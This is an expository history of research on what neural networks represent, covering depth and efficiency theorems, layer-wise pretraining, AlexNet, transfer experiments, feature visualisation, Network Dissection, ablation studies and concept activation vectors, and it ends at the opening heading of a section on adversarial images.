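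According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nicholas Shea proposed in 2007 that the vehicle of content is a region of activation space in which vectors cluster, rather than a single activation vector or the set of units responsible for it. On his account, the relations between these regions carry the content. This makes it possible to compare networks with different numbers of units, since they can have the same clusters. The clusters also take part in the processing, because later layers respond to whichever region the state is in, and this gives representations the kind of causal role that Ramsey found missing.

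Shea's proposal must specify which clusters count as vehicles of representation. Bullinaria had found that clusters based on straight-line distance put "give" with the wrong words in a network that pronounced it correctly. If those clusters were the vehicles, one would have to say that the network represented the i in "give" as long and then pronounced it short. It seems much more natural to say that straight-line distance was the wrong measure, and that the relevant regions are those that the output weights separate. Shea's view can probably accommodate this, since it requires the clusters to be causally involved. But then a tree drawn from activation vectors is only a first guess at what a network represents, and one also has to find out how the differences between clusters affect the rest of the network.

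### Networks as evidence about people

All of these arguments were about people. Systematicity mattered because human thought is systematic. Ramsey, Stich and Garon cared whether a four-unit network had beliefs about fish only because the network could model how people might turn out to lack beliefs.

In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to produce the past tense of English verbs. After training on many regular verbs, it began to produce forms like "broked", as children do, and later stopped. Many people took this as a sign that children might learn the past tense without learning a rule. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the network did badly on some new regular verbs and that a rule was needed. Both sides were interested in the network as a model of children's learning rather than as a useful tool, and they disagreed about whether its successes and mistakes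 were enough like a child's.

Bullinaria studied hidden states to understand dyslexia. He scaled down all the weights of his trained reading network as a crude model of brain damage. The plots based on output weights had shown that words that break the usual pronunciation rules lay closest to the borders between sounds, which explained why the network lost words like "pint" first and began to pronounce them by the rules. Some patients with brain damage do this too. Others can still read familiar words but lose the ability to read made-up ones, and none of the kinds of damage he tried had this effect. The traditional theory of reading can explain both kinds of patient because it has one route for known words and another for sounding out new ones. Bullinaria held that a single network could not fully replace that theory until it could produce both patterns of reading loss.

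Using networks this way had an obvious weakness. Hinton called backpropagation highly implausible as a model of learning in real brains, because it sends signals backwards through the connections. A network that learned about families by a method no brain uses might also represent them in a way no brain does. Hinton argued that his results showed what learning by gradual error reduction can achieve, which made it worth looking for a more realistic method with the same effect. For that purpose, he only needed to show that sensible representations can arise without a designer. Exactly which representations a particular network had learned mattered much less, and researchers seldom had a practical reason to find out, because the networks did little that anyone depended on.

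## What depth added, 2006 to 2014

Moving a car slightly to the left in a photograph can change thousands of pixel values, though a person hardly notices. A program that recognises cars has to cope with such changes. Until about 2012, engineers mostly handled this by choosing by hand which features to compute from the pixels, such as how many edges run in each direction within a small patch, and then training a fairly simple classifier on them. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, described this feature engineering as a way of making up for a weakness in the learning algorithms. They wanted networks to learn the features, and they expected networks with many layers to be good at it.

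### Why more layers should help

Depth helped partly because later layers can reuse what earlier layers detect. A unit that responds to vertical edges is useful for recognising doors, table legs and the letter H. In a network with only one hidden layer, every hidden unit works directly from the pixels, so a door unit and a table-leg unit must each detect edges separately. With more layers, they can share an edge unit. The opportunities for sharing grow quickly with depth. With ten units per layer, there are 1,000 routes through three hidden layers and a million through six, although the six-layer network has only twice as many units.

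Bengio and colleagues also hoped that later layers would be more abstract. The concept of a car covers images that look very different, and it can be partly defined by less abstract concepts, such as wheels and windows. Each layer might remove a little of the variation that doesn't matter, such as position, angle and lighting. The neuroscientists James DiCarlo and David Cox had described the brain's visual system in similar terms in 2007. Every possible photograph of one car is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. Because the car can turn and move smoothly, these points form a curved sheet. The sheet for a different object is tangled up with it, so no linear readout can separate the two. A series of layers might gradually flatten the sheets and pull them apart until a linear readout works, without adding any information about the car.

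A network that recognises cars from any angle may discard the angle, which other tasks, such as driving, require. Bengio and colleagues therefore preferred representations that disentangle the causes of an image, keeping identity, angle and lighting but encoding them separately. They admitted they did not know how to turn this into a goal for training. Ordinary training rewards correct labels, which a network can produce without separating the other causes.

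### The efficiency argument

George Cybenko proved in 1989 that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as one likes, provided the layer is big enough, so depth isn't strictly necessary. The argument for depth is that a single layer may have to be impractically large.

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, demonstrated this with a function that takes only two hidden units:

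t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½)

As x goes from 0 to ½, t(x) rises from 0 to 1, and as x continues to 1, t(x) falls back to 0, so the graph looks like a tent. Suppose the output of this small network becomes the input to an identical copy, whose output goes to a third copy, and so on.

| Input | After one copy | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
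| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

After two copies, all four inputs have the same value, so the rest of the network must give them the same output. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) described this as folding the input space. The later layers' computation is repeated in every region that the earlier layers folded together, just as one snip through folded paper makes several holes.

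Each copy doubles the number of straight pieces in the graph. While the first copy's output rises from 0 to 1, the second copy's output traces a whole tent, and it traces another while the first copy's output falls. So two copies make four pieces, three make eight, and ten make 1,024, using 20 units in all. A network with a single hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units to produce the same graph, because the graph has 1,023 bends and each unit can bend it at only one point. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, proved that a graph with p pieces always takes at least p − 1 units in a single hidden layer and never more than p.

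Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, showed that for any whole number k, a network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units can compute a function that no network with k layers can approximate well unless it has more than 2^k units. The result holds for a wide class of networks, including the convolutional ones used for images. If k is 20, the deep network needs 24,012 units and the shallow one needs over a million. But the deep network then has 16,008 layers, far more than anyone used for recognising images. Much less depth can also make a large difference. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a proof by Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir that some functions need only a moderate number of units with two hidden layers, but with one hidden layer the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

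These theorems prove that some functions require far less computation with more layers, but not that recognising cars is one of those functions or that training would find the more efficient solution. Montúfar and colleagues noted that their counts depended on suitable weights, which might be very unlikely to arise at random.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, later proved that with random weights, the average number of pieces along a line through the input space is roughly proportional to the number of units, however many layers there are. They then trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the pieces along such lines. The count stayed close to the number of units throughout training, even though the networks reached 95% to 98% accuracy on new digits. At that rate, we would expect 20 units to make about 20 pieces rather than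 1,024. Hanin and Rolnick also found that adding a little random noise to the weights ruined Telgarsky's sawtooth.

In some cases the advantage doesn't exist even in theory. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, found that a deep network can have more pieces than every shallow network of the same size only if it has more units than inputs. One of Hanin and Rolnick's networks had 192 units, in three hidden layers of 64, and its input images had 784 pixels, so it could not have had this advantage.

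The efficiency argument makes it plausible that depth helps, but it doesn't explain why the networks people trained succeeded. The number of pieces in a network's function is also weak evidence of a good representation, since a sawtooth function can have many pieces without representing an abstract concept. Folding seems more relevant, because a network must treat very different images alike to recognise a car. Montúfar and colleagues trained two networks with 20 hidden units each to separate two classes of points. The network with two layers of ten followed the boundary more accurately than the one with a single layer, though this is only one example.

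### Learning one layer at a time

People had tried deep networks long before 2006. Hinton's family-tree network had three hidden layers, but training usually went badly with more than three. One cause is that backpropagation multiplies the error signal at each hidden unit by f′(net), the unit's sensitivity to its input. For the S-shaped function that most networks used, this factor is never more than 1/4. Unless large weights compensate, five layers reduce the signal to less than a thousandth of its size, and the earliest layers hardly learn.

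In 2006 Hinton and colleagues found a way around the problem, called layer-wise pretraining, and several other groups quickly developed it further. In one version, the researcher first trains a single hidden layer, without labels, so that its activation vector contains enough information to rebuild the input. She then fixes that layer's weights and trains a second layer in the same way on the first layer's activation vectors. After adding as many layers as she wants, she puts an output layer on top and trains the whole network on labelled examples with backpropagation. In this final stage, the hidden layers start with weights that already respond to regularities in the data instead of random weights. The resulting networks outperformed the support vector machine, then the leading method, on a standard set of handwritten digits.

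The success of pretraining without labels gave researchers a reason to think that good features need not be tied to a task. Bengio and colleagues report that pretraining each layer with labels also helped, but less than pretraining without them. If pretraining had only given backpropagation a better starting point, one might have expected pretraining with labels to work at least as well. In 2011, networks pretrained without labels also won a competition for transferring what a system has learned on one task to another.

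Pretraining soon mattered less. Arora and colleagues wrote in 2016 that there was by then less evidence that it helped. Researchers had switched to units that compute max(0, z), whose derivative f′ is 1 whenever the unit is on, so error signals no longer shrank in the same way. They also had much more labelled data and faster computers. But *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) still described depth's effect on training as poorly understood, unlike its effect on what a network can compute.

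### Units for faces and cats

Most networks trained on unlabelled images had learned to detect only simple things like edges and blobs. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, suspected that the networks and data sets were too small. They asked whether a unit could become selective for faces, as some cells in the brain seem to be, without labels showing which images contained faces.

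"Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning" (2012) described a nine-layer network with a billion weights, far larger than others of the time. The researchers trained it on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, rewarding it for keeping enough information to rebuild its input while limiting the activity of its hidden units. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. They then tested each unit on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces, by choosing a cut-off and treating any value above it as "face".

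| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best unit in a one-layer network | 71% |
| Best of 100,000 simple linear filters | 74% |
| Best unit in the deep network | 81.7% |

The unit also kept responding when a face changed position or size, or turned partly away. Other units responded selectively to cat faces and human bodies, which are common on YouTube.

A simple filter already achieves more than half of the unit's improvement over guessing, so some faces must be easy to tell from random objects without anything like a concept of a face. Le and colleagues also chose the best unit on the same images they used to score it, which gave it an advantage, although they gave the simple filters a similar one. In their best check, they used a separate program to find and remove the training images that contained faces, then retrained the network. The best unit's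 accuracy fell to 72.5%, about the level of the simple filters. So the unit in the original network had become selective because of the faces in its training data, and not merely because a large network is bound to contain some unit that suits the test by chance.

Le and colleagues showed that one unit carries information about faces in a very convenient form, across a fair range of views. They concluded that the unit had learned the concept of a face, which is too strong if a concept must also combine with other concepts or take part in inferences. They did not switch the unit off to see what would change. They also used the network as the starting point for a classifier with 22,000 categories, which reached 15.8% accuracy, a 70% improvement on the previous best. This result shows that the learned features were useful together, but not what the face unit or the cat unit contributed.

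### AlexNet

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories after learning from about 1.3 million labelled examples. Their eight-layer network, now known as AlexNet, learned from the labels by backpropagation, while the strongest competing programs relied on features that people had designed. A program made an error when the correct category was not among its five best guesses. Bengio and colleagues report that AlexNet lowered the best error rate from 26.1% to 15.3%.

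AlexNet's design gave it some tolerance to changes in position. In a convolutional network like AlexNet, each early unit receives input from only a small patch of the image, and units that detect the same feature in different patches share the same weights. Pooling then keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, so the exact position of an edge or a wheel matters less. The network learned which features to detect during training.

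Deep networks were also being used for speech recognition. Microsoft released a system based on them in 2012, and Bengio and colleagues report that such networks had cut the share of misrecognised words on one test from 27.4% to 18.5%, using the same amount of training data as the older method.

### Are early layers general and late layers specialised?

Whatever the task, and with or without labels, the first layers of image networks all learned much the same features, with units that responded to stripes at particular angles or to blobs of colour. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) says this happened so reliably that researchers who saw anything else suspected a software bug. But the last layer has to be specific to the task, since each of its units stands for one of the task's categories. Yosinski and colleagues wanted to find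 out where between these layers the change from general to specific happens.

Yosinski et al. (2014) randomly divided the 1,000 ImageNet categories into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network like AlexNet on each. For each n from 1 to 7, they then copied the first n layers of the A network, froze their weights, added layers with random weights on top, and trained only those added layers on B. If the combined network performed as well as the one trained entirely on B, the copied layers must be as useful for B as for A.

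Accuracy could also drop because neighbouring layers learn together, and new upper layers might fail to work properly with frozen lower ones even if the features are suitable. To control for this, Yosinski and colleagues also copied the first n layers of the B network, froze them, and retrained the upper layers on B. Any loss here cannot be due to the features having been learned for a different task.

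Layers 1 and 2 transferred from A to B almost perfectly. From layer 3 on, transfer reduced accuracy, but at layers 3, 4 and 5 most of the loss also appeared in the control, where the copied layers came from B itself. Specialisation was the main cause only at layers 6 and 7. Without the control, the middle layers would have seemed much more specialised than they are.

Even the late layers weren't very specialised. With all seven layers copied, accuracy on the other half fell by only about 8 percentage points. One reason is that the random halves were similar, with six or seven kinds of cat in each. When Yosinski and colleagues put man-made things in one half and natural things in the other, the drop was about 25 points. Random weights did far worse, with accuracy falling quickly when the first one or two layers were random and close to chance with three or more. This comparison was useful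 because a 2009 study of smaller networks had found that random filters worked almost as well as trained ones. The same result here would have made it hard to credit training with the features. Yosinski and colleagues cautioned that other settings might help random weights, but each network took nine and a half days to train, so they couldn't try many.

They were also surprised that letting the copied layers continue to learn on B produced networks that were on average 1.6 points more accurate than networks trained only on B, even after 450,000 further rounds of training. Learning about some categories apparently helped with others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network had just stored a separate recipe for each label.

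The experiment supports a hierarchy from general to specialised, but in a limited sense. A layer counts as general if new layers can learn to use it for another task, which doesn't establish what its units detect. A layer that detected textures like fur and metal, but not animals or machines as categories, might also transfer well between two halves of the dataset that both contain cats, and badly from machines to animals. *Optimal transfer protocol by incremental layer defrosting* (2023) also found that early layers serve as all-purpose preprocessing for related image tasks, but that learning from natural images does not force their weights to take particular values.

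### The network becomes the thing to explain

In the 1980s researchers usually knew what a network should learn. Hinton had drawn the family trees himself, so he could look for generation and nationality in the hidden units, and Elman could look for traces of the grammar he had written. But nobody can write down the rules by which people recognise a dog. The features engineers designed were, in effect, their best attempt, and in 2012 a network did much better with features it had learned. It must have learned something useful that the engineers had missed, and studying the network seemed to be the only way to discover what. Bengio and colleagues had mainly asked what makes a representation good and how to train a network to have one. Now that some networks had representations that were evidently useful, people wanted to know what those representations were.

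Philosophers had argued a great deal about the earlier networks, but Buckner (2019), in *Deep Learning*, observed that they had said little about the deep ones. Someone might understandably consider deep learning more of the same, because the units still add up weighted inputs, backpropagation still adjusts the weights, and the codes are still distributed. *Representation Learning* traces distributed representations of symbols back to Hinton's family trees. On this view, only the amount of data and computing power changed, and the old arguments about systematicity and belief apply equally to a network with a few hundred weights and one with a billion.

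The machinery stayed mostly the same, but depth could still make an important difference, because a large enough gain in efficiency can decide whether anyone is able to build a network at all. Buckner pointed out that deep networks had far exceeded the limits people had predicted for them in recognising objects in photographs and in playing Go and chess, and that there was still no generally accepted explanation of why they worked so well. If the old account of neural networks had been enough, it should have predicted these successes or at least explained them afterwards.

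The inputs were different too. Hinton gave his network one unit per person, and Elman gave his one unit per word, so their inputs were already divided into people or words. AlexNet received only pixels and had to learn any division into wheels, fur or dogs during training. This makes the question of whether a deep network has concepts more interesting but harder to answer, since nobody can interpret the weights of a unit in AlexNet's fifth layer just by looking at them, as Hinton did with his network's weights.

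## Single units or directions: vision networks, 2013 to 2020

One way to find out what a unit in AlexNet's fifth layer responds to is to run thousands of photographs through the network and look at those that activate the unit most. If they all show dogs, the unit might be responding to dogs or just to something else in the pictures, such as fur, noses or lawns. Researchers built the first tools for studying deep networks to narrow down these possibilities.

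### Working back from a unit to the image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced a unit's activation back to the pixels. (Researchers usually treat all the units that share the same weights in a convolutional network as one unit.) They ran a photograph through the network, chose one activation, and set all the others in its layer to zero. Then they reversed the steps that had produced it, one layer at a time. To undo the pooling, they returned each value to its original position, which they had recorded earlier. They set negative values to zero, as the network does, and used the layer's weights in reverse to pass the values down to the layer below. The result was a picture of what in the photograph had produced the activation.

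"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" (2013) projected the nine strongest activations of each unit in a network much like AlexNet back to the input pixels, to show which patterns in the images had caused them. Second-layer units responded to corners and to edges between colours, third-layer units to textures such as mesh, and fourth-layer units to dogs' faces and birds' legs. Some fifth-layer units responded to whole objects, such as keyboards, in many positions. The nine photographs for one fifth-layer unit seemed to have almost nothing in common, but the projections showed that the unit was responding to the grass in the background.

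The projections look like pieces of the original photograph, partly because the method reuses locations recorded from it. So Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across some photographs and measured the unit's activity. The activity fell sharply when the square covered the part that appeared in the projection, which is good evidence that the projection correctly showed what the unit responded to. The same experiment showed that a network's answer need not depend on its most active unit. In a photograph of a car with writing on it, the most active fifth-layer unit responded to the writing, but the probability the network assigned to the right answer was lowest when the square covered a wheel.

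The pictures also showed that AlexNet's first layer had few units for patterns between coarse and fine, so Zeiler and Fergus gave that layer smaller, more closely spaced patches, and the network became more accurate.

### Optimising an image

Another approach doesn't require any photographs. One holds the network's weights fixed and searches for the image that activates a unit most. Starting from an image x, such as random noise, backpropagation gives the effect of each pixel on the unit's activation a(x). One then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it:

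x ← x + η·∂a(x)/∂x

Here η is a small constant, and the step is repeated many times. Networks learn the same way, except that training changes the weights instead of the pixels. For a simple first-layer unit, the derivative for each pixel is just the weight on that pixel, so the method produces a picture of the unit's weights, much like the ones Hinton drew by hand. The method also works for units in later layers. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced it in 2009, and Karen Simonyan and colleagues applied it to convolutional networks in 2013.

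Without restrictions, the search tends to find images that excite the unit but look like nothing in particular. Chris Olah and colleagues, who called the method feature visualisation, therefore added restrictions in 2017 that favour natural-looking images. But the philosopher Räz points out in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023) that the restrictions may introduce structure of their own, so an image may look like a dog's head partly because of the restrictions rather than the unit.

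Interpreting the image is also subjective. The 2018 survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* calls this a major limitation of such methods, since the people who invented a method usually do the interpreting. One image also may not show everything a unit responds to. When Olah and colleagues ran the search several times for the same unit, they got images resembling cats' heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees.

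### Do random directions look just as meaningful?

All this work was based on the assumption that units were the right things to look at. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested that assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). (The paper also introduced adversarial examples, which are images with changes that people barely notice but that make the network misclassify them.) They took images that the network had not trained on and collected the ones that most activated a given unit. Then they gave every unit in the layer a random weight and collected the images with the highest weighted sums of activations. If φ(x) is the layer's activation vector for image x, the weighted sum is φ(x)·v, where v is a random direction. Looking at one unit is the special case in which v has a 1 for that unit and 0 for all the others.

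The random directions appeared just as meaningful. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images that most activated one unit shared a straight diagonal stroke, and those that most activated one random direction shared a rounded top. AlexNet gave similar results. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the space of activations as a whole, rather than individual units, carries the meaning. If so, finding a unit that responds to dogs reveals little about how the network is organised, because any other direction would have been equally interesting.

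But this test was quite weak. Similar images usually have similar activation vectors, so the images at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble one another. With only ten digits, they may often be the same digit. The test also covered only the top few images. A direction whose ten highest images all show heads could still give low values to most heads and high values to many other things.

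### Network Dissection

In 2014 Bolei Zhou and colleagues found apparent object detectors in a network trained only to classify scenes, such as bedrooms and kitchens. One unit responded to table lamps, though lamps were not among the training labels. People had identified these units by looking at the image patches that most activated them, which would take far too long for larger networks. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated this process, which also gave them a better way to compare units with random directions.

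They assembled a set of images in which people had outlined and labelled regions, with 1,197 labels for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each unit, they found the cut-off that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of locations across all the images, and marked those locations. They then compared the marked area with the area of each label:

overlap score = (area both marked and labelled) / (area marked, labelled or both)

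For example, if a unit marks 300 pixels, people labelled 500 pixels "lamp", and 100 pixels are in both groups, the score is 100/700, or about 0.14. A unit counted as a detector for a label if its score for that label exceeded 0.04. If it passed for several labels, it received only the one with the highest score.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds this threshold surprisingly low. It is stricter than it looks, because each unit marks only about 0.5% of the image area. If "sky" covers 5% of that area and a unit marks nothing but sky, the unit still scores only 0.5/5, or 0.1. A unit that marked locations at random would be expected to score 0.005 at most, even for a label that covered everything. However, choosing the best of 1,197 labels makes a chance match more likely, and a score of 0.04 for something small, like a lamp, means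 that the unit misses most lamps or marks many other things.

People also checked the results. For AlexNet trained on scenes, raters had accepted written descriptions of the following numbers of units, as Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, report:

| Type of description | First layer (96 units) | Fifth layer (256 units) |
|---|---|---|
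| Colour | 36 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 21 |
| Total | 57 | 194 |

Among these units, the automatic labels were most reliable for those in the fifth layer, which interested people most. New raters approved of 71% of the automatic labels in that layer, compared with 91% of the descriptions that people had written. In the first layer, they approved of 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human descriptions.

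A network's task also affected what it learned. Training on scenes produced more object detectors than training on single objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen requires recognising the objects in it. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, and networks that learned without human labels mostly had texture detectors.

To test the claim about random directions, Bau and colleagues rotated the axes of the scene network's fifth layer. Suppose a layer has two units, one that detects lamps (L) and one that detects beds (B). Rotating by 45 degrees gives two new axes, with values of about 0.71L + 0.71B and 0.71L − 0.71B. The rotation loses no information, since adding the new values and multiplying by 0.71 recovers L, and the next layer would work as before if its weights were adjusted to undo the rotation. But neither new axis detects only lamps.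 Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to 256 units, then scored the new axes as if they were units. If random directions are as meaningful as units, the new axes should have included detectors for about as many labels as the original units did.

Instead, the number fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and the other on objects, and the number fell in both. They also found random directions whose top images consistently showed heads, but these directions matched heads less well over the whole data set. Szegedy and colleagues were probably misled by looking only at top images.

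Units matched concepts better than random directions did, perhaps because a network applies max(0, z) to each unit separately, so training does not treat all directions alike. But the test included only random directions, and other directions could still match concepts better than any unit does. A network also does not need meaningful units to do well. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers of a scene network on a rotated lower layer, accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales units' values during training, raised accuracy slightly but considerably reduced the number of detectors.

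### Removing units

A unit that matches a label closely may have no effect on the network's answers. To find out, one can remove the unit by fixing its activation at zero and then measure how much accuracy suffers, a procedure called ablation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it to ask whether the units that respond mostly to one category are the important ones. They measured this as

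selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite category and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

In a network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation (0.095) with the damage caused by removing it. In a network for small photographs in ten categories, the correlation was negative (−0.428), so removing more selective units tended to do less harm, though nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective units again mattered no more than others. Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on the small photographs, and those that did best on new photographs were damaged less by losing units than those that did worst. They suggested that highly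 selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them could mislead researchers about how networks work.

Morcos and colleagues had measured selectivity for categories, not for features, so their result did less to undermine the search for dog units and lamp units than it seemed to. A unit that responded to every wheel and nothing else might have low category selectivity, because cars, buses and bicycles all have wheels. They acknowledged that their results might not extend to such units.

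Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy also hides damage to particular categories. When they removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorts images into 365 kinds of scene, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A drop of 23 points in one category out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

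Removing units harmed the worst-affected category more than removing random directions did, so the large drops were not simply due to there being 365 categories in which one could occur. The categories harmed most also matched what the unit appeared to detect. Zhou and colleagues then tested networks they had not used to develop the method. From how well a unit matched each visual label, they correctly predicted which of the 365 categories its removal would harm most 39% of the time.

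They confirmed that selectivity did not predict a large loss of overall accuracy, so the two sets of results are compatible. A single unit usually doesn't matter to the network's general performance, but the bed unit clearly helps explain why the network recognises bedrooms, though it isn't the only factor. Removing the five units that mattered most to a category lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, but the network still recognised some of the images.

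Ablation can also mislead when several units carry the same information, because removing one may do nothing even though the information is essential. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that removing a unit shows only how a network performs without something it had during training, not whether it needed to learn it. Matthew Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the training error that penalised selectivity for categories. The resulting networks could perform even better than usual, while networks rewarded for selectivity performed worse. Discouraging selectivity also made networks more robust to natural corruptions of the images, according to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). But *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) presents evidence that selective units help a network learn early in training, so they may be useful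 even if the trained network can do without them.

### Concept activation vectors

If a concept can lie along any direction, researchers need a way to find it. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues proposed a method that starts with a concept chosen by a person. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs them all through the network, and records the activation vectors in one layer. She then fits a linear classifier that separates the vectors for the striped pictures from those for the random ones. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

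She then calculates, for each of a set of zebra photographs, how the network's "zebra" output would change if the photograph's activation vector moved slightly along this direction. For example, a layer might have two units and a stripe direction of (0.6, 0.8). If the output rises by 2 per unit increase in the first activation and falls by 1 per unit increase in the second, its sensitivity to stripes is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. The final score is the share of zebra photographs with positive sensitivity.

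The classifier alone shows only that information about stripes is present in a usable form. As Bullinaria's experiments showed, the direction means little unless it works better than directions fitted to random groups. The sensitivity adds evidence about whether the output depends on the information about stripes. However, it is calculated for very small changes, and moving a layer along the stripe direction may put it in a state that no real photograph would produce.

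According to Freiesleben, Kim and colleagues found that one network relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines, and that another associated aprons with women. Classifiers for colours were already accurate in early layers, while those for more complex concepts improved in later ones. The method can only find concepts that someone thinks to test. But unlike Network Dissection, it can test for any concept that someone can illustrate with pictures, and the concept does not have to belong to one unit.

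### Which concept is it?

It is hard to be sure which concept a unit or direction represents, and Räz argues that examples don't settle this. Philosophers distinguish a concept's extension, the collection of things it applies to, from its meaning. All these methods rely on part of an extension, because someone either chooses examples to define the concept or looks at an example and names it. Many concepts fit the same few examples. A unit that responds to aeroplanes may be detecting what we would call a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and a "stripe" direction might really represent high contrast.

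Network Dissection has the additional problem that it must choose from a fixed list of concepts. Räz compares this to Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, that the best explanation in a set may still be false because the true one isn't in the set.

Experiments by Zhou and colleagues in 2017 give a reason for caution about labelling units by the objects they seem to detect. They took a network trained to recognise objects and trained it further on scenes. One unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and in between, its best label was briefly "white" and then "crystalline". Of the 117 fifth-layer units whose labels changed, only 13 moved to a similar kind of object, while 96 moved to something similar in shape, texture or colour. The units may have changed a lot during the extra training, so this doesn't prove that the white-dog unit never represented dogs. But the results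 would make sense if the unit had been responding largely to a white, uneven texture, which in the first set of photographs usually belonged to a dog.

Räz recommends combining methods whose weaknesses are independent. Feature visualisation could go wrong because its search finds a misleading image, but fitting a concept activation vector involves no such search, so agreement between the two should raise our confidence. He adds that agreement never gives certainty and is only as reliable as the methods themselves. Agreement seems especially limited as evidence when every method uses similar photographs. For example, if all the photographed aeroplanes are shiny tubes, the methods could all give the same wrong answer, "aeroplane".

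His other suggestion, which deals with this more directly, is to create artificial images in which researchers control and label both the categories, such as animals, and intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures. They could then show the network a matt aeroplane, or a shiny tube that isn't an aeroplane. It is hard to decide in a principled way which intermediate concepts to label. Despite these doubts, Räz thinks there is evidence that networks learn relations between concepts and not just lists of examples, since units like the aeroplane detector help with several categories, such as airfields and hangars.

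### Circuits and mixed units

A unit's connections are also evidence of what it represents. Hinton could read his network's weights because he knew what each input unit stood for. In a deep network, feature visualisation can suggest what a unit's input units detect. In "Zoom In" (2020), Olah and colleagues used it to study circuits, small groups of units and the weights that connect them. They described units that detect curves, and a car detector that combines units for windows, car bodies and wheels.

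Strong positive weights from a wheel unit to the lower part of a car unit's input patch, and from a window unit to the upper part, would explain why the car unit responds to cars. They would also help with Räz's worry, since a unit built this way is unlikely to be detecting, say, just a shiny surface. But someone could still question whether the wheel unit detects wheels. Olah and colleagues believed that many units have a clear meaning and that different networks would develop the same features.

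Their own work also contained the best evidence against treating units as the basic parts of a network. The unit whose images showed cats, cars and bees was not unusual. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had already reported a unit whose best image combined a yellow dog with a bathtub, and the search for that image often produced the same hybrid wherever it started. Researchers call such units polysemantic. Network Dissection kept only the best label for each unit, so it could easily miss them, and its counts of detectors don't show how many units detect only one thing. One of its example units responded to both white oval objects and jet planes.

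Mixed units explain how both sides of the dispute could find good evidence. A unit that responds to only a few things, including cats and cars, may match "cat" far better than a random direction does and still be a poor cat detector. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains that such units had become one of the main reasons to prefer directions. The right combination of units can often pick out a feature that no single unit isolates. One explanation of mixed units, called superposition, is that networks store more features than they have units. Units are better than random directions, which was the original question in the dispute, but finding the right directions was a much harder problem.

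*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* also questions whether directions are the right things to treat as representations. In a fully linear network, doubling an activation vector doubles its effects on later layers, so a direction has the same kind of effect at any strength. But as a and b rise together from zero, a unit with the value max(0, a + b − 1) stays off until their sum passes 1. Activation along a direction may therefore affect later layers quite differently when it is weak than when it is strong.

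## Adversarial images and shortcuts: the evidence for mere statistics, from 2013

The gradient used for feature visualisation can also produce adversarial examples, which Szegedy and colleagues introduced in the same 2013 paper that compared units with random directions. One starts from a correctly classified photograph, rather than from noise, and changes its pixels very slightly to raise the network's error. Many people took such images as evidence that deep networks, however accurate, had no concepts of the objects they classified.

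### Changing the label without changing the picture

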